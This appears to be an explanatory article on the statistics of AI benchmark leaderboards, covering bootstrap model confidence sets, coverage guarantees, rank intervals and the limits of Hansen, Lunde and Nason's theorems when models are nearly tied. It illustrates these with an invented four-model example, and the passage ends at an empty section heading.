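# Coverage of bootstrap model confidence sets on AI benchmark leaderboards

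## What a leaderboard claims when it calls its top models tied

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard ranks AI models by their average score on it. Companies use leaderboards to choose models, and researchers cite them as evidence of progress. The averages come from a limited number of questions, so a small gap near the top may be luck. Some leaderboards therefore report a group of leading models whose differences in score could be due to chance. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, has 16 models in its top tier for question answering. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) placed 13 of 173 models in the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks.

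*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) formally defines such a group: a set that contains the best model, or all the best models if several share first place, with a given probability. The procedure repeatedly tests whether the remaining models are equally good and removes a poor performer each time the test rejects equality. Attaching "95%" to a leaderboard's top group is a claim of this kind. Whether the claim holds depends first on exactly what it means, and "tied" can mean several things.

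### Items and true scores

An item is one question, task or prompt on which every model receives a score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. A model's true score is its expected score over that population. The leaderboard shows the model's average score on the items drawn, and the difference between this average and the true score is sampling error.

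The population of questions that a leaderboard's claim covers is a choice. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, allow a model's ability to be either its average over one fixed benchmark or its expected score on items from a population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving test with published questions as a case where only the specific questions matter. In that case, the selection of questions adds no noise, and the only noise left is that a model may answer the same question differently on another run. But most people read a coding leaderboard as evidence about coding tasks in general, and for that reading the selection of questions is also a source of noise.

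This choice can decide whether there is a tie. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every combination of subject, question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly separated. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the average scores stayed the same, but the models' intervals overlapped and three models could each rank fourth.

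### Four models on 500 items

An invented leaderboard makes the arithmetic concrete. Four models answer the same 500 items.

| Model | Items passed | Score | Gap to A | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 72.0% | – | – |
| B | 357 | 71.4% | 0.6 points | −3.3 to 4.5 |
| C | 353 | 70.6% | 1.4 points | −2.5 to 5.3 |
| D | 330 | 66.0% | 6.0 points | 2.1 to 9.9 |

The standard error measures the typical size of the sampling error. For pass/fail items it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n the number of items. For model A this gives the square root of 0.72 × 0.28 / 500, or 2.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so A's runs from 68.1 to 75.9.

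Models A and B answered the same items, and an item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Subtracting their scores item by item, which gives the paired differences, therefore cancels much of the luck in which items were drawn. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, where the covariance comes from shared difficulty. On the invented leaderboard, the difference between any two models has a paired standard error of 2.0 points, compared with about 2.8 if they had been tested on separate sets of items. The 2.0 figure fits Wang's rule of thumb that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is about as large as that of a single model.

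A and B would disagree on about 100 of the 500 items. A alone might pass 52 and B alone 49, so A would lead by three items out of 101 disagreements. The other items don't show which model is better.

Pairing also affects which models enter the top group. D's own interval, 61.8 to 70.2, overlaps A's, so a rule based on overlapping intervals, such as the one *MÖVE* uses, would call A and D tied. But the paired interval for the gap between them lies entirely above zero.

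The formula is enough for an average, and Miller regards anything more elaborate as unnecessary. Ranks and the largest gap among many models have no such formula, so analysts often use the bootstrap. The analyst records each item as a row holding all four models' scores, which are kept together to preserve the pairing. The analyst then draws 500 rows at random from the 500, putting each back before the next draw, so that some rows turn up several times and others never. The scores and the ranking are recomputed from the drawn rows, and the whole process is repeated a few thousand times. The variation between resamples approximates the variation that fresh items would have produced.

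### What the 95% refers to

Suppose someone drew a fresh set of 500 items a thousand times, ran the four models on each set and applied the same rule to the results. They would get a thousand top groups, some of them {A, B, C}, others {B} or {A, C}. Coverage is the probability that a group produced this way contains what it is meant to contain. The nominal level is the coverage claimed for the procedure, for example 95%.

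Nobody can measure a rule's actual coverage from a real leaderboard, because the true scores are unknown. Researchers have to prove it or estimate it from simulations in which they set the true scores. Coverage also depends on how far apart the models are. Keeping the best model in the group is easy when it leads by ten points and much harder when several models are close, so the same rule can reach its stated coverage in one situation and fall short in another.

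The 95% describes the procedure that produces the set of top models. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage is a property of a long sequence of intervals, not of any one of them. A reader who sees the set {A, B, C} therefore cannot conclude that it contains the best model with probability 95%. This mistake is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training misread intervals as probability statements about the true value.

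### Five meanings of a tie

Let G be the reported top group, here {A, B, C}, and let M* be the model or models on the leaderboard with the highest true score. "Tied at the top" can mean any of five things.

| Claim | In symbols | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G contains one given best model | P(j is in G) ≥ 95% for each j in M* | Confidence statement |
| G contains all best models | P(M* ⊆ G) ≥ 95% | Confidence statement |
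| Each model's reported ranks contain its true rank | P(all true ranks covered) ≥ 95% | Confidence statement about the whole table |
| G contains only best models | G ⊆ M* | Does not follow from coverage |
| The members of G are equal | Same true score throughout G | Does not follow from coverage |

*Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference* (Kim and Ramdas, 2025) distinguishes between covering each best model and covering all of them at once. If A, B and C are tied for first place and a rule keeps each of them 95% of the time, it may keep all three only 85% of the time, since it can drop each one in different draws of the data. The paper also lists a weaker guarantee, that the set contains at least one best model. When there is only one best model, the three guarantees are the same. A developer worried about its own model being left out needs only the guarantee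 for a given best model. A reader who wants the list to include every best model needs the guarantee for all of M*, the full set of best models, which Hansen and colleagues designed the model confidence set to provide.

Rank statements cover every competitor, not just the top group. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) gives each competitor an interval of possible ranks, so that all the intervals contain the true ranks simultaneously with the stated probability. The competitors whose intervals start at rank 1 form the top group. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that a procedure aimed directly at the top can produce a smaller group, because it does not also have to get the lower ranks right.

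A coverage guarantee doesn't keep weaker models out, since a group that always contained every model on the leaderboard would have perfect coverage. Hansen and colleagues accept large sets when the data carry little information, and count this as a strength of the method. As a result, a short, noisy benchmark tends to have a crowded top tier, and membership in it is weak evidence of quality. No rule can guarantee both that it names at least one model and that it names only the best. If A's true score were a hundredth of a point above B's, 500 items could hardly separate them, and a rule that had to pick one would be wrong nearly half the time.

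Reading "tied" as "equal" is the most harmful interpretation because it is what the word seems to mean. Failing to find a difference shows only that the data are compatible with there being none. The interval for A's lead over B runs from −3.3 to 4.5 points, so B could also be three points better than A, or A four points better than B. Xu and colleagues describe their tiers as unresolved rankings and do not claim that the models are exactly equal. *MÖVE*, however, takes the 16-model tier as a sign of comparable performance and tells practitioners that they can choose within it by other criteria, such as sustainability, "without sacrificing QA quality". The 16 models may well be close, but overlapping intervals do not establish that.

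Showing that two models are nearly equal takes a different calculation, in which the analyst first fixes a margin below which a difference does not matter. Neuhof and Benjamini use two points as an example for MMLU. Their test checks whether a gap exceeds the margin, so a negative result does not prove equivalence. Proving equivalence requires the whole confidence interval for the gap to fit between −2 and +2 points. With an observed gap of 0.6 points between A and B, that would take roughly 3,900 items instead of 500.

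### The true rank of a tied model

Claims about ranks also require choosing a definition of true rank, because the literature has two for models that tie. Suppose that models A, B and C have the same true score and D has a lower one.

Mogstad and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of strictly better models, as do Khosravi and Huo. Among four models, if A, B and C are equally good and D is worse, then A, B and C all have rank 1 and D has rank 4.

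Al Mohamad and colleagues assign each tied model all the ranks that its tied group occupies. With 1 as the best rank, these run from one plus the number of strictly better models to the total number of models minus the number of strictly worse ones. If A, B and C tie ahead of D, each of the three has the rank set {1, 2, 3}, and D has {4}. They define ranks this way because the order within a tie is arbitrary, and a tiny change in true performance could produce any of those ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) applies this definition to AI benchmarks.

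Suppose a procedure reports ranks 1 to 2 for model B. The report is correct under the definition that counts strictly better models, but wrong under the shared-range definition because it omits rank 3. An interval that contains the full range always contains the single rank, but an interval that contains the single rank may not contain the full range, so the same procedure in the same simulation can have higher coverage under the first definition. Mogstad and colleagues prove that, for large samples, their intervals also cover the full range.

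The stricter standard matters in practice even if no two models are ever exactly equal. Suppose the true scores differ by a hundredth of a point, with A first, C second and B third. B then has rank 3 under both definitions, so the reported range of ranks 1 to 2 is wrong under either. Yet the results on 500 items would look almost the same as they did under the exact tie.

### Using the same scores twice

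A leaderboard uses the same scores to pick out the leading models and to state how certain the result is. A 95% interval covers a model's true score 95% of the time if someone chose the model before seeing the results. That guarantee no longer applies when the analyst picks the model because it scored highest, since a high score is partly due to good luck.

The effect can be large. If 20 models have identical true scores and, for simplicity, independent errors, the top scorer's 95% interval lies too high whenever at least one of the 20 errors exceeds 1.96 standard errors upwards. The chance of that is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, so the interval covers the winner's true score only about 60% of the time, even though coverage averaged over all 20 models is still 95%. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) describes the general pattern, in which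 ordinary intervals reach their average coverage by covering the true values too rarely for the most extreme estimates and too often for unremarkable ones.

Forming a top group by comparing each model with the leader can exclude equally good models more often than the 5% test level suggests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. With each of the six pairs tested at the 5% level, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the runs. When all pairs have about the same standard error, this happens exactly when the lowest scorer is significantly below the highest. A rule that keeps every model not significantly worse than the leader would therefore have dropped at least one of the equally good models in about 19% of runs. Its coverage of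 all the best models would be near 81%, not the nominal 95%.

A procedure's error rate can account for the use of the data to choose a model. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among all the comparisons that might matter. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, it lowered the rate of false findings to 4.2%. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives the general principle that if a set of intervals has a 95% chance of being right for all models at once, it has at least that chance of being right for whichever model is chosen from the data, however the choice is made.

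Testing all six comparisons on the invented leaderboard at a joint 5% level widens the intervals. Two models must now differ by 2.64 standard errors, or 5.3 points, instead of 1.96 standard errors to be separated. D is still significantly below A (by 6.0 points) and B (by 5.4), but no longer below C (by 4.6). A and B therefore have ranks 1 to 3, C has ranks 1 to 4, and D has ranks 3 to 4. The top group is still {A, B, C}, although one of its members, C, can no longer be separated from D.

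Even a correct joint guarantee holds only on average over all the leaderboards that could have resulted. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reports a simulation of 2,000 datasets in which 90% Bonferroni intervals covered the selected winner more than 90% of the time overall, but less than 90% of the time in the datasets where the wrong candidate had won. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) develops intervals whose coverage holds given which winners were selected, a stronger guarantee than usually comes with a reported top group. Using the same scores for selection and inference does not in itself invalidate the usual average guarantee. The guarantee fails when a rule's error rate doesn't account for the whole selection process, which has to be checked for each rule.

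## How the model confidence set is built and what its proof guarantees

Hansen and colleagues designed the model confidence set for economists who compare forecasts of quantities such as inflation, but the procedure has few requirements for what it compares. Each candidate needs a loss on every occasion, with lower losses being better. On a benchmark, the occasions are items, and the loss can be 1 minus the score, so a failed item has a loss of 1 and a passed item has a loss of 0.

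### Loss differences and the equality hypothesis

The basic quantity is the difference between two models' losses on the same item. For models i and j and item k,

dᵢⱼ(k) = Lᵢ(k) − Lⱼ(k).

On a pass/fail item, this difference is 1 if only model i fails, −1 if only model j fails, and 0 if both pass or both fail. Its expected value, μᵢⱼ, is j's true score minus i's. A best model (a member of M*) has μᵢⱼ ≤ 0 against every other model j on the leaderboard. Since the procedure uses only differences on shared items, it keeps the full benefit of pairing.

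Hansen and colleagues assume that μᵢⱼ is the same for every k. Items drawn at random from one population satisfy this assumption. Forecasts may not, because forecasters learn from their errors, and *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption questionable for that reason. The bootstrap version also requires every difference to have nonzero variance. This fails if two entries have identical results on every item, as when someone submits the same model under two names.

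For any set of models M, the equality hypothesis is that μᵢⱼ = 0 for every pair in M. It is true for M* and false for any set that contains both best and weaker models. Rejecting it for {A, B, C, D} shows only that the four true scores are not all the same.

A more direct approach would test, for each model, whether any competitor beats it. Economists call these tests of superior predictive ability. Running one for each of m models at level α/m, and keeping the models that no competitor significantly beats, would also produce a valid confidence set, by the Bonferroni argument. Hansen and colleagues prefer to test equality because the small level α/m makes it hard to exclude any model. The hypothesis "no competitor is better" is also awkward to test because it covers everything from an exact tie to a huge lead, and the test statistic behaves differently across that range. Under the equality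 hypothesis, all the gaps between models are exactly zero.

### Testing, removing and stopping

The procedure combines an equivalence test, which checks the equality hypothesis, with an elimination rule, which picks the model to remove.

1. Let M be the full list of models.
2. Test at level α whether all models in M are equally good. For a 95% set, α is 5%.
3. If the test does not reject equality, stop and report M. If it does, remove the model that the elimination rule picks and go back to step 2.

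The level α stays the same in every round. If only one model remains, there is no other model to compare it with, so the procedure stops and always reports at least one model.

Hansen and colleagues give two versions of the test, both built from t statistics, that is, differences divided by their standard errors.

| | Range statistic | Maximum t statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Each model with each other model in M | Each model with the average of M |
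| t statistic | tᵢⱼ = average of dᵢⱼ(k) over items, divided by its standard error | tᵢ = average loss of i minus the average loss across M, divided by its standard error |
| Test statistic | The largest tᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs | The largest tᵢ |
| Model removed | The worse model in the pair with the largest tᵢⱼ | The model with the largest tᵢ |

Both versions eliminate the model responsible for the size of the test statistic. Bernardi and Catania (2014), in *The Model Confidence Set package for R*, print the second elimination rule with the variance in the denominator instead of its square root. This change can lead to a different model being eliminated when the variances are unequal. Hansen and colleagues now recommend the range statistic because it produces smaller sets.

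### Critical values from a recentred bootstrap

The largest of several t statistics needs a higher threshold than the 1.96 used for a single comparison. The threshold depends on the number of models and on how strongly their results are correlated. Two versions of one base model, for instance, tend to fail the same items. No general formula covers all these cases, so Hansen and colleagues estimate the threshold with a bootstrap.

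The bootstrap must simulate gaps between equal models, but D trails A by 6.0 points in the observed data, so D's deficit in the resamples varies around 6.0 rather than zero. The analyst therefore subtracts the observed gap from each resampled gap. This is called recentring. If D trails A by 7.1 points in one resample, the recentred gap is 1.1 points, which gives a t of 0.55 with a standard error of 2.0.

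The analyst does the same for every pair and records only the largest recentred t in the resample. The maxima from a thousand resamples show how large the range statistic tends to be when luck is the only source of differences. Their 95th percentile is the critical value for a 5% test. The p-value is the share of the maxima that exceed the statistic from the real data. In their appendix, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010) print the inequality in the p-value formula the wrong way round, which would make strong evidence look weak. The Python package arch uses the correct inequality.

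Later rounds reuse the same resamples, leaving out the models already removed. This saves computation and keeps random variation between sets of resamples from affecting the comparison between rounds.

Economic observations from neighbouring months are related, so the original bootstrap draws blocks of consecutive observations. By default, the arch software sets the block length to the square root of the sample size, or 22 for a benchmark with 500 items. Independent items need a block length of 1, which gives the ordinary item bootstrap. With longer blocks, the order of the rows in the data file affects the result.

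The other default is the level, which differs between packages. arch uses α = 0.05 and the range statistic, while the R package MCS uses α = 0.15 and the maximum t statistic, according to its documentation on R-universe, a package repository. An analyst who accepts the R defaults therefore gets an 85% set instead of a 95% set, so a leaderboard that reports a model confidence set without its level omits the main part of the claim.

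### The procedure on four models

A real analysis of the invented leaderboard would bootstrap the critical values from the item-level scores. If all differences have the same standard error and the scores are approximately normal, a table of the studentized range gives nearly the same values. The studentized range is the distance between the highest and lowest of several independent normal values, divided by the standard deviation of one value. A University of Washington table lists its 5% critical value as 3.63 for four values and 3.31 for three. Dividing by √2 converts these to 2.57 and 2.34 on the scale of a t statistic for a difference.

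With a paired standard error of 2.0 points, the six comparisons are as follows.

| Pair | Gap in points | t |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| B and D | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| C and D | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| A and C | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the first round, the range statistic is 3.0, which exceeds the critical value of 2.57. The test therefore rejects equality, and the procedure removes D, the worse model in the pair that produced the statistic. D's t against C is only 2.3, but one large enough deficit against any model is sufficient for removal. In the second round, the largest remaining t is 0.7, below the critical value of 2.34, so the procedure stops and reports {A, B, C}.

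The maximum t statistic leads to the same set. D is 4.0 points below the average of the four models, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so its t is 3.3, above the critical value of about 2.24. After D is removed, C is 0.7 points below the average of the remaining three and has a t of only 0.6.

The critical value falls as the procedure removes models, so a smaller t is enough to remove a model in later rounds. Suppose C had passed 336 items instead of 353, putting it 4.8 points behind A with a t of 2.4. A single test of all pairs with a critical value of 2.57 would not separate C from A. The sequential procedure would first remove D, then compare 2.4 with the new critical value of 2.34 and remove C as well. Statisticians call such methods step-down procedures.

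Adding close competitors can keep a model in the set even though its own answers have not changed. If six models with scores between those of A and D are added, the largest t is still 3.0, but the table gives 4.47 for ten models, which raises the threshold to 3.16. The test no longer rejects equality, so all ten models stay, including D. If the six added models had scored around 40%, the procedure would have removed them in the first rounds. The threshold would then have fallen back to 2.57, and the procedure would have removed D as before.

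### MCS p-values

Hansen and colleagues define an MCS p-value for each model, which lets a reader work out what the set would have been at another level. To compute them, the analyst continues the eliminations until one model is left and records the p-value of the equality test in each round. A model's MCS p-value is the largest test p-value up to and including the round in which it is eliminated. The last model gets a value of 1 by convention.

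| Order of removal | Model | p-value in that round | MCS p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | D | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Second | C | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Third | B | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Last | A | 1 | 1 |

These values again rely on the normal approximation. A model belongs to the set at level 1 − α exactly when its MCS p-value is at least α. D's p-value of 0.014 is below 0.05 but above 0.01, so D is outside the 95% set but inside the 99% set.

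The MCS p-value is a running maximum because the procedure stops at the first round whose test does not reject equality. In an example from Hansen and colleagues, the p-values in the first three rounds are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02. At α = 0.03, the procedure would stop in the second round, because 0.04 exceeds α. The model due to leave in the third round would stay, even though that round's test would have rejected equality, so its MCS p-value is 0.04 rather than 0.02.

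An MCS p-value is not the probability that a model is the best, so B's 0.76 does not mean that B has a 76% chance of being the best, and A's 1 does not mean that A is certain to be. Such probabilities require a Bayesian analysis, which starts from prior beliefs about the models.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The proof does not depend on the formulas for the two statistics. It uses three properties of the test and the elimination rule, which Hansen and colleagues state as Assumption 1. As the number of items n grows, the following must hold for any set M of models on the leaderboard:

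- (a) If the models in M are equally good, the probability that the test rejects equality has an upper limit of at most α.
- (b) If they are not equally good, the probability that the test rejects equality approaches 1.
- (c) If they are not equally good, the probability that the elimination rule picks a member of M* approaches 0.

The procedure reports a set G at level 1 − α. By Theorem 1, as n grows, the probability that G contains all of M* has a lower limit of at least 1 − α, and the probability that G contains any particular model outside M* approaches 0. By Corollary 1, if there is only one best model, the probability that G consists of exactly that model approaches 1.

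To follow the proof, suppose that the true scores are 71% for A and B, 70% for C and 66% for D, so that M* = {A, B}. Standard errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. With 500 items, the standard error is 2 points, so C's true deficit of one point is half a standard error. With 50,000 items, the standard error is 0.2 points, so C's deficit is five standard errors and D's is 25. The true gap between A and B is zero, so the t statistic for that pair reflects only sampling noise and does not grow with the number of items.

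While C or D is still in the set, the equality hypothesis is false. When n is large, the test almost certainly rejects it (property b), and the model removed is almost certainly a weaker one (property c). The range statistic satisfies property (c) because, as n grows, a weak model's t against a best model increases without limit, while a best model's t against a weak one becomes more and more negative. The probability of losing A or B during these rounds therefore approaches zero.

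Once C and D are eliminated, the set is {A, B} and the equality hypothesis is true. By property (a), the probability that the test rejects this hypothesis is at most about 5%. A best model can now be lost only through such a rejection, so the probability of keeping both is at least about 95%. The second part of the theorem follows from the same two properties, since the test keeps rejecting equality until every weak model is eliminated.

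Repeated testing usually creates more chances for error, as it did in Mandujano Reyes's simulation of pairwise tests. Building the model confidence set takes three tests in this example, but the first two hypotheses are false, so rejecting them is correct. Only rejecting the third would be a mistake.

The argument also works for larger ties. If A, B and C were all best, one test might wrongly remove one of them and a later test might remove another. But the second mistake can happen only in the 5% of draws where the procedure has already failed, so it makes those failures worse but not more frequent. The family-wise error rate, here the probability of wrongly removing at least one best model, therefore stays at or below α.

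Corollary 1 implies that when one model is strictly best, coverage rises to 100% as the benchmark grows, because the procedure eventually removes every other model and never removes the last one. The nominal 95% level is a lower bound, and the error rate can stay near 5% in the limit only if two or more models are exactly tied for first place.

Approaching that limit can take a very large number of items. If A's true lead over B were the observed 0.6 points, a direct test of the two models would need about 21,000 items to have a 50% chance of detecting it. Theorem 1 holds the gaps between models fixed while the number of items grows, so it does not give the coverage at 500 items. Kim and Ramdas also object that Hansen and colleagues state their assumptions for fixed sets of models, whereas the algorithm tests sets selected using the data.

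### Coherency and Theorem 2

Assumption 1 does not require a direct link between the test and the elimination rule. With enough data, no link is needed because both detect the weak models. With limited data, a test may reject equality without identifying any one model as the reason.

The quadratic-form test, which Hansen and colleagues also discuss, can reject equality without identifying a model to remove. It combines all the models' deviations from their average into one number. Suppose two models pass 361 of 500 items and two others pass 339, and the paired standard error is again 2.0 points. The quadratic-form statistic is 9.7, above its critical value of 7.8, so the test rejects equality. But the largest t for any pair is 2.2, below the 2.57 required for the range test to reject. There is evidence that the four models are not all equal, and no single comparison is strong enough to justify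 removing one. Hansen and colleagues compare this to knowing that there has been a murder without knowing who did it. An analyst who used this test would have to run further tests on subsets of the models before removing any.

Theorem 2 holds at a fixed sample size n. If the probability that the test rejects equality and the elimination rule also picks a best model is at most α, then G contains all of M* with probability at least 1 − α.

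The proof is based on the first round in which the elimination rule picks a best model. Only weaker models have been removed before this round, so M* is still complete. The procedure removes the best model only if the test rejects equality, which by assumption has a probability of at most α. Otherwise it stops with M* intact. Later rounds occur only if a best model has already been removed, so they cannot raise the probability of losing at least one.

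To show that a test and a rule meet the condition, Hansen and colleagues introduce coherency. Let P be the true probability, and let P₀ be the probability after shifting all the loss differences so that every true gap is zero. A test and an elimination rule are coherent if

P(test rejects and rule picks a best model) ≤ P₀(test rejects).

The recentred bootstrap tries to reproduce this shifted distribution, so coherency links the risk of eliminating a best model to a probability the analyst can estimate.

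The range statistic is coherent. The procedure can remove a best model only if that model's largest t exceeds the critical value. Under P, a best model's expected loss is no higher than any competitor's. Shifting the gaps to zero removes any lead it has, which makes a large t against it more likely. The probability that some best model has a large t is therefore no greater under P than under P₀. Under P₀, that probability is at most the probability that any model has a large t, which is the probability that the test rejects. The same reasoning covers the maximum t statistic, because a best model's expected loss is never above the average of the set.

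Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) report in their *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"* that a programming error had paired a test with an elimination rule that did not fit it, and that this mismatch could produce poor coverage.

Even with coherency, P₀(test rejects) still has to be checked. If it were at most 5% for every set the procedure tests, Theorem 2 would guarantee 95% coverage on a 500-item benchmark. But the bootstrap only approximates the critical value, and the proof that this approximation is accurate again relies on n growing. Arnold and colleagues therefore describe the bootstrap procedure's coverage guarantee as only asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of large samples.

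### Choosing the set from the data

The coverage claim for the model confidence set already accounts for choosing the set from the data. M* is fixed but unknown, while the confidence set G varies from one draw of items to another, because the number of rounds and the models removed depend on the data. The probability in P(M* ⊆ G) ≥ 95% is taken over these draws, so it includes every way the data can influence G. An ordinary confidence interval works the same way, since the data determine both of its endpoints.

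The guarantee covers only choices that are part of the procedure, so it does not cover a developer's decision to look at {A, B, C} and then add items until C drops out. Arnold and colleagues point out that the method assumes that the sample size is chosen independently of the data and that the set is calculated only once, at the end. The guarantee also applies only to the models entered, so leaving out a better model that nobody submitted does not count as an error.

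The 95% coverage is an average over all draws, and coverage among sets of a particular size can be far from 95%. If a leaderboard has only two models and their true scores are equal, the procedure keeps both in about 95% of draws and removes one in the rest, so overall coverage is about 95%. But every single-model set is missing one of the two best models, so coverage among those sets is zero.

If one of the two models is instead better by a hundredth of a point, and the set built from 500-item results contains only one model, that model is the better one only slightly more than half the time. If one model is better by ten points, a single-model set is almost always right. A single-model set looks the same in all three cases, so a reader cannot tell from the set or its nominal level which case applies.

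The set also gives no information about how good its members are in absolute terms. It depends only on the differences between models' losses, so adding the same amount to every model's loss on an item leaves it unchanged. The set therefore does not correct the upward bias in the leader's score.

Models in the same confidence set may still differ in performance. When the six close competitors joined the leaderboard, the 95% set contained all ten models, including D, even though D was still significantly worse than A in a direct comparison.

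## What the proof leaves open when models are nearly tied

The proof of Theorem 2 focuses on the first round in which the elimination rule picks a best model to remove. The theorem's assumption limits the risk in that round to α, and the proof concludes that α also limits the risk for the whole procedure. But the set of models remaining in that round depends on the data through the earlier eliminations, and a limit that holds for a set fixed in advance may not hold for one that depends on the data. Theorem 1 has a different weakness on a crowded leaderboard, because it describes benchmarks so large that every real gap between models far exceeds the sampling error.

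### A limit for each set and a limit for the whole path

Kim and Ramdas object that Hansen and colleagues state their conditions for sets fixed in advance, but apply those conditions in the proof to the "random, data-driven subsets" that the eliminations produce. Kim and Ramdas call this "a fundamental gap in the proofs of their theorems" and credit Johanna Ziegel, a statistician at ETH Zürich, with pointing it out. They think the conditions would have to hold uniformly over the possible sets, and they doubt that this is true in practice without a further correction for multiple testing.

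To see which step fails, let S be the set that remains when the elimination rule first picks a best model. If A is the only best model among A, B and C, then S can be {A, B, C}, {A, B} or {A, C}. The procedure can lose A only if the test rejects equality for S, and

P(test rejects S) = sum over all sets M of P(S = M and test rejects M).

The condition in Theorem 2 limits each term on the right to at most α, but the theorem requires the whole sum to be at most α. The sum has three terms with three models, and 4,095 with 13 models and one best model.

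An artificial procedure shows that the sum can exceed α. In this example, there are 100 equally likely draws of the data, A is again the only best model, and α = 5%. The test always rejects equality in the first round. In the second round, the test on {A, C} would remove A only in draws 6 to 10, and the test on {A, B} would remove A only in draws 51 to 55.

| Draws | Removed first | Next set tested | Outcome for A |
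|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | A | {B, C} | Lost in the first round |
| 6–10 | B | {A, C} | Lost in the second round |
| 11–50 | B | {A, C} | Kept |
| 51–55 | C | {A, B} | Lost in the second round |
| 56–100 | C | {A, B} | Kept |

For each of the three sets, the chance of wrongly removing A is exactly 5%, but the procedure removes A in 15 draws out of 100, so its coverage is 85%. Theorem 2 is therefore false as a general statement if its condition means a separate limit for each fixed set.

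If the limit instead applies to the random set S, the proof is correct and gives at least 95% coverage at any number of items. Someone would then have to show that the real test satisfies this stronger condition. Coherency isn't enough to show this, because its proof also deals with one fixed set at a time.

### Theorem 1 survives when the gaps are fixed

Kim and Ramdas direct their criticism at Theorem 1 as well, but a short argument repairs that proof without stronger assumptions. The first time the procedure removes a best model, all of M* is still in the set. Either the set is exactly M*, or it also contains weaker models. The probability of losing at least one best model is therefore at most

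P(test rejects M*) + sum over all larger sets M containing M* of P(rule picks a best model from M).

The first term is at most α in the limit by property (a) of Assumption 1. Each term in the sum approaches zero as the number of items grows, by property (c). A fixed list of models has a fixed number of such sets, so the sum approaches zero too. The bound holds whichever path the data produce through these sets, because it covers all of them.

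So the procedure does have asymptotic coverage of at least 95% when the models and the gaps between them stay fixed, and Corollary 1 still holds for the same reason. The argument fails in the setting that interests Kim and Ramdas most, where the number of models can grow with the number of items, because the sum then keeps gaining terms. *Model Class Selection* (2025), which appeared after the objection, still lists Hansen and colleagues' procedure among methods with asymptotic coverage.

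### Gaps about as small as the sampling error

Theorem 1 establishes coverage as the number of items grows and the gaps between models stay fixed, so any nonzero gap eventually becomes many standard errors wide. It therefore gives little assurance about coverage when models are nearly tied. On the invented leaderboard, which has 500 items, a true gap of one point is only half a standard error.

Statisticians study near ties by setting the gap between two models' scores to c/√n, where n is the number of benchmark items and c is a constant. The gap then shrinks as the benchmark grows, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the gap stays the same number of standard errors. With c = 44.7 points, the gap is always one standard error.

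| Items | Standard error | Chance of detecting a fixed gap of 1 point | Chance of detecting a gap of 44.7/√n points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 points | 7% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.63 points | 35% | 17% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 99.9% | 17% |

The last two columns give the chance that a direct 5% test of two models finds the weaker one significantly worse. The calculation shrinks the gaps as n grows, which keeps the models nearly tied while the normal approximation improves. On a real benchmark, the gaps do not shrink as items are added. Properties (b) and (c) both fail along this sequence, however large n becomes, so a larger sample does not by itself produce the conditions that Theorem 1 requires.

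For the same reason, coverage with fixed gaps is a weaker claim than uniform coverage. Let P stand for the full distribution of the models' scores, including their true gaps. The two guarantees differ in where the worst case enters:

- Fixed gaps: for each P separately, the coverage has a lower limit of at least 1 − α as n grows.
- Uniform: the lowest coverage over all P at each n has a lower limit of at least 1 − α as n grows.

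Under the fixed-gap guarantee, the number of items needed may depend on P. A leaderboard with a one-point gap may need 50,000 items and one with a gap of a tenth of a point may need five million, and no number is enough for all leaderboards. Under the uniform guarantee, one number of items brings coverage close to the nominal level for every P in the class. Someone with 500 items and unknown gaps needs the uniform guarantee. Kim and Ramdas use "uniform coverage" to mean covering all of M* instead of each best model separately, but their guarantees are also uniform over distributions.

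Hansen and colleagues knew that near ties matter, since they used gaps of this form in one of their simulation designs. In that design, the models' expected losses are evenly spaced, and the worst model trails the best by λ/√n. With 100 models, λ = 5 and uncorrelated losses, the runner-up is less than 4% of a standard error behind the leader. Simulations show how the procedure performs only in the cases tried, so they cannot provide the uniform guarantee that the theorem lacks.

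### Three models and several possible paths

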